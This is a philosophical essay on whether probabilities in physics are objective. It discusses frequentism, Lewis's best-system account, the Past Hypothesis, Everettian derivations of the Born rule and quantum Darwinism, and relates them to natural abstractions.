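Traditional frequentists avoided sampling error by defining probability as the limiting frequency of an outcome in an endless series of trials. No actual series is endless, so their definition depends on what would happen if the trials went on forever, which the observed trials don't determine.

Hubert's proposal in *Reviving Frequentism* is to let physics settle it. Consider a repeatable process whose trials are uncorrelated, and let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the first $n$ trials that have a given outcome in a world with initial condition $x$. The outcome has probability $p$ if, however small a tolerance $\delta$ you choose,

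$$\lambda\big(\{x : |F_n(x) - p| \geq \delta\}\big) \to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

where $\lambda$ is a measure of typicality over the initial conditions of the universe. In plain terms, the frequency gets close to $p$ in nearly all possible worlds.

The definition also has consequences for finite series. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the worlds in which the share of heads differs from one half by more than 0.02 have a total size of less than 0.01%. When the mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times, he got 5,067 heads, a share that differs from one half by only 0.0067.

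This gets rid of the spurious 0.07 bits and the serial numbers, because $p$ is no longer a finite tally. But the probabilities now come from $\lambda$ rather than from one world, and that measure again needs justifying. Requiring uncorrelated trials is also in some tension with Goldstein's view, which Hubert quotes approvingly, that there is no real difference between a typicality measure of 1/2 and one of 3/4. Two outcomes are uncorrelated if the size of their overlap equals the product of their sizes, so the requirement depends on such intermediate values. One could reply that these values are only steps in a proof, and that only the conclusion about nearly all worlds has physical meaning. That seems fair for coins, where the conclusion also holds for many other measures.

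### Which boxes belong in the count?

The amount of information two chunks share depends on which boxes you count and how you pair the chunks. With all 1,000 boxes in the warehouse, two chunks from the same box share 1 bit. If you add 4,000 hot boxes from the warehouse next door, 90% of the boxes are hot and the chunks share 0.47 bits. If you count only the hot aisle, they share 0 bits. If you instead pair each chunk with one from a randomly chosen box, they share essentially no information, whichever boxes you count.

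These choices affect how much information the temperature carries, but other choices can change which latent is natural. Suppose half the boxes at each temperature contain helium instead of air. Two chunks from the same box then also share 1 bit about the kind of gas. The temperature alone no longer mediates between them, so a natural latent must also include the kind of gas.

This is the reference-class problem, which John Venn raised in the nineteenth century. To find the chance that John Smith, aged 50, will live to 61, you have to compare him with similar people, and the answer can depend on which similarities you use. In an infinite collection, the limiting frequency can also depend on the order in which you list the members. With endless supplies of hot and cold boxes, you can list two hot boxes for every cold one and make the limiting frequency of hot boxes 2/3.

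Hubert answers that physics determines both the class and the order. The class is the actual series of trials, extended as the laws of physics would extend it, and the trials have a natural order in time. This works reasonably well for a coin that someone keeps tossing, but less well for boxes that sit side by side, because relativity gives no observer-independent time order to events that happen at the same moment in different places. A finite tally needs no order, but even then the laws don't determine which future boxes would continue the series. If the owner switches to helium next year, whether that continues the process or starts a new one depends on what one wants to predict.

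The choice of class therefore depends partly on the observer's purposes, but once the class is fixed, its frequencies are facts that anyone can check. Some classes are also much more useful than others. Temperature will be a natural latent in almost any large and varied collection of boxes of air, though the number of bits differs between collections.

### Objects that occur only once

If a trial happens only once, the frequency of each outcome is either 0 or 1. Von Mises accepted this limitation and said that the probability of winning a battle had no place in his theory. Hubert also accepts it, and suggests that probabilities for single cases may be only degrees of belief.

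For natural abstractions, this brings back the one-point distribution, under which every variable is an exact natural latent and none carries any information. Having many parts or lasting a long time does not change this for a unique object. If you tally a thousand views of one ball, its size is the same in all of them and so carries zero bits. The size becomes informative only if you put the ball in a collection with other balls.

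Frequencies therefore suit concepts that apply to many things, such as "ball" and "temperature", better than concepts of individuals. People everywhere have recognised the Moon, for example, but to treat it as a latent, a frequentist would have to count it among other moons, other bright objects in the sky, or other large rocks.

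## Are the probabilities part of the best summary of the world's history?

Tallies include every chance fluctuation and don't help with objects that occur only once. The philosopher David Lewis based probabilities on what actually happens without equating them with tallies. On his view, they are part of the best short summary of the world's whole history. Such a summary would depend on the world, not on what anyone knows about it, as a territory-first theory of abstraction requires.

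### Laws and chances as a summary

*Determinism and Chance* (Loewer 2001) describes Lewis's account, which compares all the systems of axioms whose theorems are true. A list of every fact is very informative but far too long, while a few trivial truths are simple but uninformative. The best system strikes the best balance between simplicity and informativeness, which Lewis calls strength, and the laws of nature are the regularities that follow from it. If some of the axioms assign probabilities, Lewis also judges the system by its fit, which is better the more probable the system makes the actual history. Objective chances are the probabilities in the best system.

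Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. A summary that lists every result fits perfectly but has 10,000 entries. "Independent tosses with chance 1/2" is far shorter. Changing the chance to 0.5067 makes the actual sequence only about two and a half times as probable, which is too small a gain in fit to justify the extra digits. Changing it to 0.6 makes the sequence about $10^{77}$ times less probable. If these were all the tosses in history, the chance of heads would plausibly be exactly 1/2, even though the frequency of heads was 0.5067.

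This also removes spurious correlations. In the earlier example, 100,000 samples of two independent variables with 100 values each showed about 0.07 bits of mutual information. A system that reproduced the observed frequency of every pair would make the samples about $2^{7000}$ times as probable, but it would need $99 \times 99 = 9{,}801$ extra numbers, each improving the fit by less than one bit on average. Lewis never specified exactly how to weigh simplicity against fit, but under any sensible weighting the best system makes the two variables exactly independent.

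One-off events can have chances too, as long as the general axioms cover them. The Moon therefore needs no collection of other moons.

### Chance in a deterministic world

Lewis himself didn't think that this would help a determinist. "There is no chance without chance", he wrote, and he allowed a deterministic world only chances of 0 and 1. Loewer thinks Lewis wrongly assumed that chances always come from dynamical laws, which give the chance of a later event given the history so far. Deterministic dynamical laws do allow only chances of 0 and 1. But a best system could also contain a probability distribution over the initial conditions of the universe. If that made the system much more informative and only slightly less simple, its probabilities would be objective chances, even though each initial condition has only one possible future.

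Loewer and David Albert, a philosopher of physics, propose three axioms for a classical world:

1. The dynamical laws.
2. The Past Hypothesis: the universe began in a macrostate of extremely low entropy.
3. The Statistical Postulate: the probability distribution over the microstates compatible with that macrostate is uniform by the Liouville measure.

A system that specified the exact initial microstate would fit even better, but it would bring back the one-point distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains that such a system is not the best because its description of the initial state would be far more complex. On this account, histories that never happen get some probability because the actual history takes too long to describe.

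Like Goldstein, Loewer denies that anyone's ignorance can explain physical behaviour, such as ice melting in warm water. Jaynes's rule would also prescribe the same distribution in a world where entropy fell throughout history, whereas best-system chances would differ there because the best summary of that history would be different.

Degrees of belief still have a role, because under Lewis's "Principal Principle", people should match them to the chances they accept. Someone who accepts the three axioms and then measures a gas should rule out the microstates that conflict with the measurement and keep a uniform distribution over the rest. This is close to what Jaynes recommends, but here the distribution is based on a fact about the world.

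### Why the past needs its own axiom

Suppose a glass of water has a half-melted ice cube in it. We drop the Past Hypothesis and spread the probability uniformly over the macrostate $M$, the set of all microstates that match the glass as it looks now. Let $F$ be the set of microstates in $M$ whose entropy will be higher in an hour. By Boltzmann's volume argument, $F$ fills nearly all of $M$.

Reversing every molecule's velocity swaps past and future. It also preserves volume and leaves the glass in $M$, because half-melted ice looks the same whichever way its molecules are moving. So the microstates in $M$ whose entropy was higher an hour ago take up as much volume as $F$, which is nearly all of $M$. The reasoning that correctly predicts more melting in the next hour therefore also implies that the ice was almost certainly more melted an hour ago, and that the cube grew by itself out of warmer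 water.

A toy model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised in 1907 gives a numerical example of this. A hundred balls lie in two boxes, and at each step somebody picks a ball at random and moves it to the other box. The rule is random, but a long run of it looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. On average, any excess over 50 in the left box shrinks by 2% per step. If you look in at some moment of a very long run and find 75 balls on the left, you should expect $50 + 25 \times 0.98^{100} \approx 53$ there a hundred steps later, and the same number a hundred steps earlier. But if you know that the run began 35 steps ago with all 100 balls on the left, you should expect about 85 there halfway between then and now, while your prediction for the future stays the same.

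Applied to the universe, the mistaken inference implies, among other things, that there was never an ice age, that the fossils in museums didn't come from living dinosaurs, and that the cosmic microwave background isn't left over from a big bang (Dogramaci 2026, *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*). The Past Hypothesis blocks the inference, just as knowing how the run of balls began does. In the overwhelming majority of microstates that started at very low entropy and match the present, entropy mostly rose along the way. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) notes that the hypothesis fixes only the universe's initial macrostate and leaves the microstate to the uniform distribution. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) calls it a common view that the thermodynamic direction of time comes from combining a time-symmetric distribution with this one asymmetric condition.

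Restricting the uniform distribution to the low-entropy macrostate adds one axiom and greatly improves fit. *Measures, Explanations and the Past* (Callender, 2004) quotes Roger Penrose's estimate that the probability of such a beginning is 1 in $10^{10^{123}}$, though Callender has reservations about the calculation. If Penrose is right, the restriction raises the probability density at the actual initial microstate by a factor of $10^{10^{123}}$.

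All this assumes that history did begin that way. Dogramaci asks what could justify believing it, since nobody observes the beginning, and a uniform prior leaves the hypothesis improbable whatever we observe now. Its simplicity could justify a higher prior, but the philosopher Eddy Chen has constructed a rival that he argues is just as simple. In this "Boltzmann Bubble" hypothesis, the universe is nearly always in equilibrium and our surroundings are the smallest fluctuation that would produce what we see. Dogramaci argues that no appeal to simplicity will defeat it. Dogramaci finds the conclusion unbelievable and suggests that time-asymmetric laws might be the only way to avoid it, but admits that it would be odd to learn from philosophy that the laws are time-asymmetric.

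This is a problem about how we know the chances, and it doesn't show that there aren't any. A bubble world would have a different history and a different best system. But the problem means that people need their own priors before they can learn the distribution from the evidence.

### What natural abstractions gain

If the three axioms are the best system, $P$ is a fact about the world's history. The man who set the heater knows the temperature of his gas, but his knowledge doesn't change $P$.

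The package also supplies intermediate probabilities, which typicality couldn't. The reweighted measure discussed earlier correlated two events in separate chunks at a given temperature. If the uniform distribution over the early universe makes those events independent, a different initial distribution could still make them correlated, and the outcome in a single pair of chunks would be little evidence against it. If the two events match, that distribution fits better by a factor of 1.5. But it is a worse summary because it is much more complicated. Since collisions tend to erase such correlations, it would have to be tuned extremely precisely.

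So history and simplicity together make the chunks independent given the temperature. For complete microstates, which never recur, simplicity does nearly all the work.

### Simple in which language?

How simple a claim is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (Callender and Cohen, 2010) uses Nelson Goodman's example of "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not first examined before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are green" is a complicated claim. The same is true of measures. In a language with a basic word for reweighted volume, the reweighted distribution is uniform, and ordinary volume needs the correction factors.

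Lewis noticed an even worse case. For any system $S$, however long, we can introduce a predicate $F$ that is true of everything in the worlds where $S$ holds and of nothing in other worlds. "Everything is $F$" is then as informative as $S$ but very short, so it would be the only law.

His solution was to require that the basic vocabulary refer to perfectly natural properties, a privileged class that he took to be part of the world. Mass and charge are plausible examples. A theory of natural abstractions that gets its probabilities from Lewis therefore assumes naturalness. It assumes that the properties of particles are natural and is meant to derive that temperature is too, so it isn't quite circular. But Callender and Cohen object that nobody could ever find out which properties are perfectly natural. Someone with unlimited computing power who had seen all of history could know which system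 was best in a given vocabulary, but not whether that vocabulary was the right one.

They propose instead that a system is best relative to a chosen set of kinds. Physicists might choose mass and charge, and ecologists rabbits and foxes. Once the kinds are fixed, the best system doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and Lewis's $F$ is excluded because no scientists are interested in it. This makes laws and chances knowable, but it explicitly reintroduces the observer's interests. Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that one can deal with predicates like $F$ without either remedy.

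The Past Hypothesis also has a vocabulary problem because, like any statement about Boltzmann entropy, it requires a choice of macrostates. According to *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, that choice has to rest on an "epistemologically motivated coarse-graining". Loewer himself writes that the package is informative "especially relative to our ways of carving up the world macroscopically". The hypothesis might be massively complex if it were stated in terms of the positions and momenta of particles.

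Dorst, in *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?*, mentions the usual replies, that laws may be vague and may refer to non-fundamental properties. These replies defend the Past Hypothesis as a law, but they don't remove the observer's macrovariables from it. Dorst also mentions a more promising alternative, Penrose's proposal to describe the beginning by its geometry. Penrose suggested that the Weyl curvature, roughly the part of spacetime's curvature that grows as matter clumps together, was very small at the start, and an axiom stating this wouldn't mention entropy.

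Dorst himself asks why anyone should care about an efficient summary of history. He argues that the laws are instead the principles that would be most useful for prediction to "creatures like us". Such creatures already know that the past was different from the future, so their best system doesn't need the Past Hypothesis. It needs only a rule, applicable at any time, that spreads probability uniformly over a physical system's current macrostate. This rule gives conflicting probabilities for the same history when applied at different times, but Dorst thinks that is harmless in a tool for prediction. He grants that creatures who knew more about the future than the past would have a very different best system. His view may be a reasonable theory of laws, but it doesn't help someone who wants abstractions that aliens would share.

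### "Not even false"

In 2006, the philosopher of physics John Earman called the Past Hypothesis "ill-motivated and ill-defined" and, borrowing an insult from Wolfgang Pauli, "not even false". He objected that Boltzmann made his argument for gases, and that several things it relies on may not exist for a universe that obeys general relativity.

One of them is the measure. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* reports that even in highly simplified cosmological models, estimates of the probability of inflation (a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe) have differed by up to 85 orders of magnitude depending on the measure chosen. Callender gives another example. Space today is close to flat, and by one common estimate the density parameter that measures flatness must have equalled 1, accurate to 59 decimal places, very early on. This looks like an astonishing coincidence if you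 spread probability evenly around 1, but under another measure that physicists have proposed, any other value would be surprising.

Entropy is just as uncertain. *Time as a Cosmological Phenomenon* (2025) states the hypothesis in terms of the total entropy of matter and gravity, but it isn't clear that such a total is well defined for the universe as a whole. It is also unclear why low total entropy at the beginning of the universe should mean that a cup of coffee in a room on a planet starts out far from equilibrium.

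Gryb's (2021) *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* adds a dilemma that would remain even if mathematicians solved the technical problems. Gryb argues that the size of the universe makes no observable difference, so a measure shouldn't count two universes that differ only in size as separate possibilities. Any measure that stays the same over time counts them separately. A measure that changes over time avoids this, but Boltzmann's explanation depends on comparing volumes at different times by the same standard.

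There are partial replies to Earman's objection. Lazarovici and Reichert (2018), in *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis*, propose a Boltzmann entropy for particles that attract one another by Newtonian gravity. They also defend a model by Sean Carroll in which an arrow of time is typical, so the universe needs no special beginning. Gryb's later thesis derives an arrow of time in simple models by treating overall size as redundant. These proposals might make the second axiom unnecessary, but the Newtonian ones don't answer Earman's point about relativity. I think his objection is serious for any claim that physicists already have the best system of our universe. It matters much less for a box of air, if one can give the air its own probabilities without deriving them from those of the whole universe.

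### From the universe to one box

The Albert–Loewer distribution covers possible histories of the entire universe, and presumably very few of them contain this particular box. To get probabilities for the box, you have to condition on a description of it. How much information two chunks share then depends, for example, on whether the description includes the result of the coin toss that set the heater. The distribution determines an answer for each description but not which description to use, just as frequencies didn't settle which boxes to count. With it, though, people who agree on the description must agree on the answer, even if nobody has ever tallied such boxes.

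In principle, that answer exists for anything one can describe. Albert applies the idea to the fact that spatulas are usually in kitchens, and Loewer extends it to all the special sciences, including Malthus's law of population growth. Callender and Cohen accept the account of thermodynamics for the sake of argument but doubt that it extends to the special sciences. Physicists define probabilities over positions and momenta, whereas ecologists define them over variables such as the number of one-year-old females. A history that is typical by one measure could be atypical by the other, and Callender and Cohen see "not a shred of evidence" that the two sets of probabilities are the same.

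Albert and Loewer can reply that if rabbits kept obeying a law that the cosmic distribution makes improbable, this would be like a die landing on 3 in every throw by luck, so a lasting regularity is evidence that the distribution makes it probable. Callender and Cohen answer that people are very good at finding patterns, so some of the patterns they find may well be luck. Albert and Loewer's reply is convincing for regularities that have held in a huge number of independent cases, and it is much stronger for temperature than for "rabbit". Even where it is convincing, though, it infers the probabilities from the regularity and doesn't derive the regularity from physics.

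*The best Humean system for statistical mechanics* (Frigg and Hoefer, 2015) offers a more local version of Lewis's idea. Its rules assign chances to kinds of set-up, such as a gas released from one half of a box, and a good rule summarises what happens in set-ups of that kind throughout history. This avoids appealing to the entropy of the universe, and it avoids the awkward step of fitting a distribution to a single initial condition. But it needs a list of kinds of set-up, so it is closer to frequentism and has a milder form of frequentism's reference-class problem.

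### Would physics work without objective probabilities?

In *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, Ismael (2009) argues that every usable theory needs an objective measure over states, whether or not its laws are deterministic. Nobody knows the exact state of the universe, so what we know about even a well-isolated experiment is compatible with a comet destroying the laboratory or all the air collecting in one corner. The dynamical laws allow these outcomes and provide no way to rank them against ordinary ones. Without a ranking, a theory makes almost no predictions, and evidence can hardly ever count for or against it. Loewer says that adding probabilities improves a system's fit. Ismael goes further, arguing that fit has no objective meaning beyond logical consistency until a theory has a measure.

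Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities still requires facts. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If the side lengths are evenly spread, half the cubes have sides under 1 cm. If the areas of their faces are evenly spread, a quarter do. The right figure depends on which cubes the factory actually makes. Ismael thinks the measure over microstates is likewise an empirical claim about how real systems are distributed.

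The usual objection is that Laplace's demon, who knows every particle's state, would have no use for probabilities. Ismael accepts this but says that the demon would still be missing the probability that a system in macrostate $A$ will end up in macrostate $B$. The demon couldn't work this out from the laws, and the actual frequencies would be only evidence for it. An advocate of best systems would disagree, since a demon who knew all of history could look for the best summary of it. But the demon would then need a standard of simplicity and a language to apply it in.

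Gallow agrees that deterministic chances are more than opinion but thinks ignorance is part of what they are. Persi Diaconis and colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands the same way. A coin tossed by hand might happen to start in exactly the same state, yet we give it a 1/2 chance of heads, and the only relevant difference seems to be what we know. But a casino with a loaded die can't defend itself by saying nobody knew it was loaded. Gallow's account therefore combines the world's dynamics with reasonable initial beliefs.

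Ismael is right that experiments can refute a bad measure, so the choice of measure isn't merely a matter of taste. But experiments test a measure only through its checkable predictions, and measures that differ only in finer detail pass the same tests. Ismael's measure therefore has the same limit as Gallow's reasonable beliefs. It can support mediation for pressure readings, but hardly for complete microstates.

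## Does quantum mechanics supply objective probabilities?

All the candidates so far add probabilities to classical laws that contain none. Real gases obey quantum mechanics, whose textbook rules include probabilities from the start. A quantum state $|\psi\rangle$ gives each possible outcome of a measurement a complex number called an amplitude. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, has two outcomes, so its state is

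$$|\psi\rangle = a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle, \qquad |a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1.$$

Under the Born rule, a measurement gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$. In general, outcome $i$ has probability $|\langle o_i|\psi\rangle|^2$, where $|o_i\rangle$ is the state in which outcome $i$ is certain. Schlosshauer and Fine point out in *On Zurek's derivation of the Born rule* that no experiment has found a violation of the rule.

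Between measurements, the quantum state follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, so all the randomness enters with the Born rule. The kind of probability the rule supplies depends on what happens during a measurement, and physicists disagree about that.

### Chances, typical positions or branches

In collapse theories, the state sometimes jumps at random. GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed the best-known version in 1986. In it, each particle's state spontaneously becomes localised about once every $10^{16}$ seconds (some 300 million years). A litre of air contains so many particles that this would happen millions of times a second. Nobody has yet detected such a jump, but if they do occur, the Born probabilities are objective chances and determinism is false. David Albert has suggested that the jumps could also replace the Statistical Postulate.

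Bohmian mechanics is deterministic. Particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state guides their motion. Here the Born rule is a claim about typicality. For nearly all initial positions, as measured by $|\psi|^2$, the frequencies in long series of measurements agree with the rule. This raises the earlier questions about choosing a measure again. However, Detlef Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghì also derive a limit on knowledge in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*. In a typical Bohmian universe, no observer can know a particle's position more precisely than $|\psi|^2$ allows, which they call absolute uncertainty. No invention would remove this ignorance, unlike that of Jaynes's chemists, which ended when somebody discovered a new element.

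In the many-worlds view, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every outcome happens, each on its own branch of the universal state. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude. The view has no jumps or extra particle positions, and its dynamics are deterministic, so the original problem returns. The problem is arguably worse here, because it isn't clear what a probability of 0.9 could mean if every outcome is certain to occur.

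Unlike a fully specified classical universe, a fully specified quantum universe can contain parts that share information. Under a classical one-point distribution, no part of the system has any entropy. But two qubits in the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ have zero entropy as a pair and 1 bit each, because they are entangled. These entropies are computed from the branch weights, however, so we still need a reason to treat the weights as probabilities.

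### Deriving the rule when everything happens

David Deutsch proposed in 1999 to derive the Born rule from decision theory, and *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) made the argument rigorous. Suppose an agent knows the universal state and cares about the rewards that her future selves will receive. She can choose between two games that each measure a particle in an equal superposition of "+" and "−". Game A pays her on "+" and game B pays her on "−". If, after either game, her future selves erase the record of the result and keep only the money, or the lack of it, the two games leave the universe in exactly the same state.

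Wallace assumes that the agent's preferences depend only on the state her acts produce, that she doesn't care about branching or erasing in themselves, and that her present and future preferences agree. It follows that she is indifferent between the games, as she would be if each result had probability 1/2.

If "+" has weight 2/3, her future self on that branch can make an irrelevant measurement that splits it into two branches of weight 1/3 each. She then has three branches of equal weight, two of which pay, so she should bet as if "+" had probability 2/3. An obvious rival strategy is to count the original two branches equally, whatever their weights. Wallace replies that there is no fact about how many branches there are, because branching happens all the time and the count depends on how finely one divides the state.

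The argument is ingenious, but it defines probability by the preferences of rational agents. Wallace answers that classical probability is no better off, since people simply postulate that degrees of belief should match known chances. The philosopher Jansson objects to the assumption that preferences depend only on the final state. She thinks we can't defend this assumption for an agent in many worlds unless we already have a notion of probability.

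The physicist Wojciech Zurek uses a symmetry he calls envariance, short for environment-assisted invariance. Take a system and its environment in the state

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|s_1\rangle|e_1\rangle + |s_2\rangle|e_2\rangle\big).$$

Swapping $s_1$ and $s_2$ pairs each system state with the other environment state. Swapping $e_1$ and $e_2$ then restores the original joint state. The second swap acts only on the environment, so it can't change the system. Since the system ends up as it began, the first swap can't have changed it either. Zurek, in *Probabilities from Entanglement, Born's Rule from Envariance*, concludes that the two outcomes must be equally probable. For a qubit with $|a|^2 = 0.9$, he would use extra environment states to divide the first term into nine parts, giving ten terms with equal amplitudes, nine of which have outcome 0.

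Zurek regards these probabilities as objective, because an observer can know the state of the whole perfectly and still be unable to predict the part. Schlosshauer and Fine find the approach promising but identify hidden assumptions, including that $s_1$ has the same probability as its partner $e_1$ and that swapping states of the environment does not change the system's probabilities. They conclude that one always has to "put probabilities in to get probabilities out". Zurek's later version states such assumptions explicitly. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) adds that it remains unclear what Zurek's probabilities are.

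A third derivation treats the probabilities as an observer's degrees of belief about which branch they are on. After a detector has recorded a result but before anyone looks at it, there are copies of the observer on both branches, and each can wonder which branch it is on. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, add the principle that an observer's beliefs about the outcome shouldn't depend on what happens elsewhere in the universe. Rearranging the environment then leads to the Born rule, much as in Zurek's proof. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, thinks this needs a far more careful account of how the mathematics corresponds to physical events, such as an observer being on a branch.

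### Do the branches already depend on the rule?

Agents can only bet if there are separate branches for them to occupy, and many-worlds theorists get these from decoherence. When a system interacts with its surroundings, the environment ends up in a different state for each outcome, which suppresses interference between the outcomes. If each of 1,000 photons ends up in one of two states, depending on the outcome, and the two states have an overlap of 0.9, the interference terms are multiplied by $0.9^{1000}$, or about $2\times10^{-46}$.

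That is tiny, but it isn't zero. If the reason for ignoring it is that small amplitudes are improbable, the argument has assumed the Born rule. Baker (2006), in *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, concludes that the Deutsch–Wallace derivation is circular. *One world versus many* (2009) similarly argues that Wallace derives the rule because he has already assumed it. Dawid and Thébault (2015) go further and call the combination of decoherence and decision theory incoherent, because decoherence needs a stronger notion of probability than decision theory provides. According to *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), without the Born rule nobody can be sure that the branches are well behaved enough for the proof.

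Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, gives the best reply. He argues that we can neglect the interference terms because they make almost no difference to how everything else evolves, not because they are improbable. His example is Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that moves chaotically. Without decoherence, quantum mechanics would predict that its motion becomes radically different from the classical one in under 20 years. With decoherence, which sunlight alone is enough to cause, it predicts the classical behaviour that astronomers see. Astronomers can check this prediction without using probabilities. Franklin adds that squared amplitudes can't be probabilities before decoherence, since interfering amplitudes can cancel.

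Dawid and Thébault (2024), in *Decoherence and Probability*, answer that a small number might reflect only how the theory is written. To know that it represents a small physical effect, one must first interpret the amplitudes as some kind of weighting of possibilities. They accept that this weighting need not be an ordinary probability, and in their own proposal it can even be negative before decoherence. Wallace argues in defence that the dynamics makes the length of a state vector a natural measure of how much a state has changed.

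Physicists defend the Liouville measure in almost the same way, and the defence has similar strengths here. It makes belief in branches reasonable, which is all that Franklin claims, but it doesn't turn the branches' weights into probabilities. To get probabilities, each derivation adds a premise about rational preference, rational belief or how probabilities respond to swaps.

### Eight collisions on a billiard table

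The Born probabilities might be the source of all other probabilities, whatever their own nature. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that every successful practical use of probability traces back to quantum uncertainty. Wentworth's version of the gas example also relies on chaos to amplify such uncertainty, and Albrecht and Phillips estimate how quickly this amplification happens.

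Suppose a ball of mass $m$ and speed $v$ rolls a distance $l$ to its next collision. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow its sideways position and momentum both to be exact. If the width of its state is $w$, the point of impact is uncertain by

$$\Delta b = \sqrt2\left(w + \frac{\hbar\, l}{2wmv}\right),$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. Making $w$ smaller increases the second term, so there is a best width, $w = \sqrt{\hbar l/2mv}$. For a billiard ball that weighs 160 grams and rolls one metre at one metre per second, even this gives an uncertainty of $5\times10^{-17}$ metres, less than the size of a proton. But each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about $1 + 2l/r$, where $r$ is the ball's radius. This factor is 70 for a radius of 2.9 cm, so the uncertainty grows to the size of the ball after

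$$n_Q = \frac{\ln(r/\Delta b)}{\ln(1+2l/r)} \approx 8$$

collisions. From then on, it is uncertain which ball will be hit next. Bumper cars would need 25 collisions.

In air, the uncertainty before the first collision is 2.9 nanometres, about 18 times the radius of a nitrogen molecule. The formula gives −0.3 collisions for air and 0.6 for water. Albrecht and Phillips explain that the formula breaks down for values below 1, because quantum uncertainty dominates from the start.

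This explains why anyone should be uncertain about the molecules at all, which Filan pressed Wentworth on. Even an observer who knew the exact quantum state of the air couldn't predict which molecules would collide. Similarly, if the coin toss that set the box's temperature is a quantum event, the probability of 1/2 for each temperature is a Born probability.

Albrecht and Phillips offer what they call only a plausibility argument that coin tosses are quantum events. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, which Albrecht and Phillips attribute to molecules jostling in water. They calculate that this changes the number of turns a coin makes by about half a turn, enough to randomise the result. But their figures imply a coin that spins more than 600 times a second. Coins tossed by hand turn a few dozen times a second, which reduces the effect to a few hundredths of a turn,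 though variations in the force of the toss would add to it.

They also invite counterexamples, and the physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π, which isn't a quantum event. They reply that such a bet is fair only if nobody chose the position with the digit in mind, and that quantum noise in the chooser's brain guarantees this. But a person who hasn't computed the digit seems to have a good reason for a probability of 1/10 that doesn't depend on quantum noise in anyone's brain.

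Albrecht and Phillips's case is much stronger for gases, but it still doesn't show that the probabilities are objective chances. In Bohmian mechanics, the particles' initial positions would determine every collision, and in many worlds, every possible collision would happen. Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that their argument works for only some interpretations. They also expect the Boltzmann distribution to follow from the quantum state of a gas alone, but they don't derive it.

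### Many copies of one fact

Quantum mechanics also has an account of why different observers agree. When you look at a tree, you catch a tiny fraction of the photons that bounced off it. Somebody next to you catches different photons and sees the tree in the same place. Zurek's explanation, quantum Darwinism, is that the environment makes many copies of certain facts about a system, and observers learn those facts from separate copies. The copied facts concern the system's pointer states, which interaction with the environment leaves undisturbed.

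Let $S$ be the system, and let $F$ be a fragment that consists of $m$ of the $N$ parts of its environment. The mutual information is $I(S;F) = H(S)+H(F)-H(SF)$, where each $H$ is the quantum version of entropy (the ordinary formula applied to the weights of a state's independent alternatives). Let $m_\delta$ be the smallest fragment size at which

$$I(S;F) \geq (1-\delta)\,H(S).$$

The redundancy is then $R_\delta = N/m_\delta$, roughly the number of observers who could each learn nearly everything about the fact. If any 10 photons out of 1,000 are enough, the redundancy is 100. *Exact Tradeoff Between Quantum Error Correction and Quantum Darwinism* (2026) uses a definition of this kind with $\delta = 0.1$.

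For example, suppose a system qubit and $N$ environment qubits are in the state

$$a|00\dots0\rangle + b|11\dots1\rangle, \qquad |a|^2 = 0.9.$$

Any fragment short of the whole environment behaves like a list of identical records, which all read 0 with weight 0.9 or all read 1 with weight 0.1. The entropies of $S$, $F$ and the two together are all

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47,$$

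so each fragment holds 0.47 bits about the system. A single qubit is enough, and the redundancy is $N$. The whole environment holds twice as much, because it and the system together have zero entropy, but the extra 0.47 bits are accessible only to somebody who controls every last qubit.

| $\lvert a\rvert^2$ | Bits in each fragment | Bits in the whole environment | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | $N$ |
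| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.94 | $N$ |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.023 | $N$ |

As long as neither amplitude is zero, every qubit in the environment records the answer to "0 or 1?", whatever the value of $a$. Only the number of bits of information in that answer depends on $a$, just as Alice and Dan shared a latent but gave it different amounts of information. The answer is also an exact natural latent between any two separate fragments that together leave out at least one qubit, because either fragment reveals it and, given the answer, neither fragment carries any further information about the other.

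But once an observer has read one record, he is on a branch where the outcome is settled, and the other records give him zero further bits about it. So Born weights don't make the temperature informative to the man who set the heater.

Real records are imperfect. Suppose $|a|^2 = 0.5$ and each copy has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. One copy holds 0.53 bits, three hold 0.86 and four hold 0.92, so the redundancy falls to $N/4$. *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording* (2026) compares noise in the environment with noise in an apparatus that passes the information on, and finds that apparatus noise does more damage in the cases it considers. As with the lengths of string, errors that all the copies share don't average out.

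Molecules in an environment also interact with one another, which can scramble the records. In some cases in *Modelling quantum measurement dynamics* (2026), an observer needs a large fraction of the environment to learn anything, so there is no redundancy. *Redundancy from Subsystem Thermalization* (2026) describes one way redundancy can survive even as the environment approaches thermal equilibrium.

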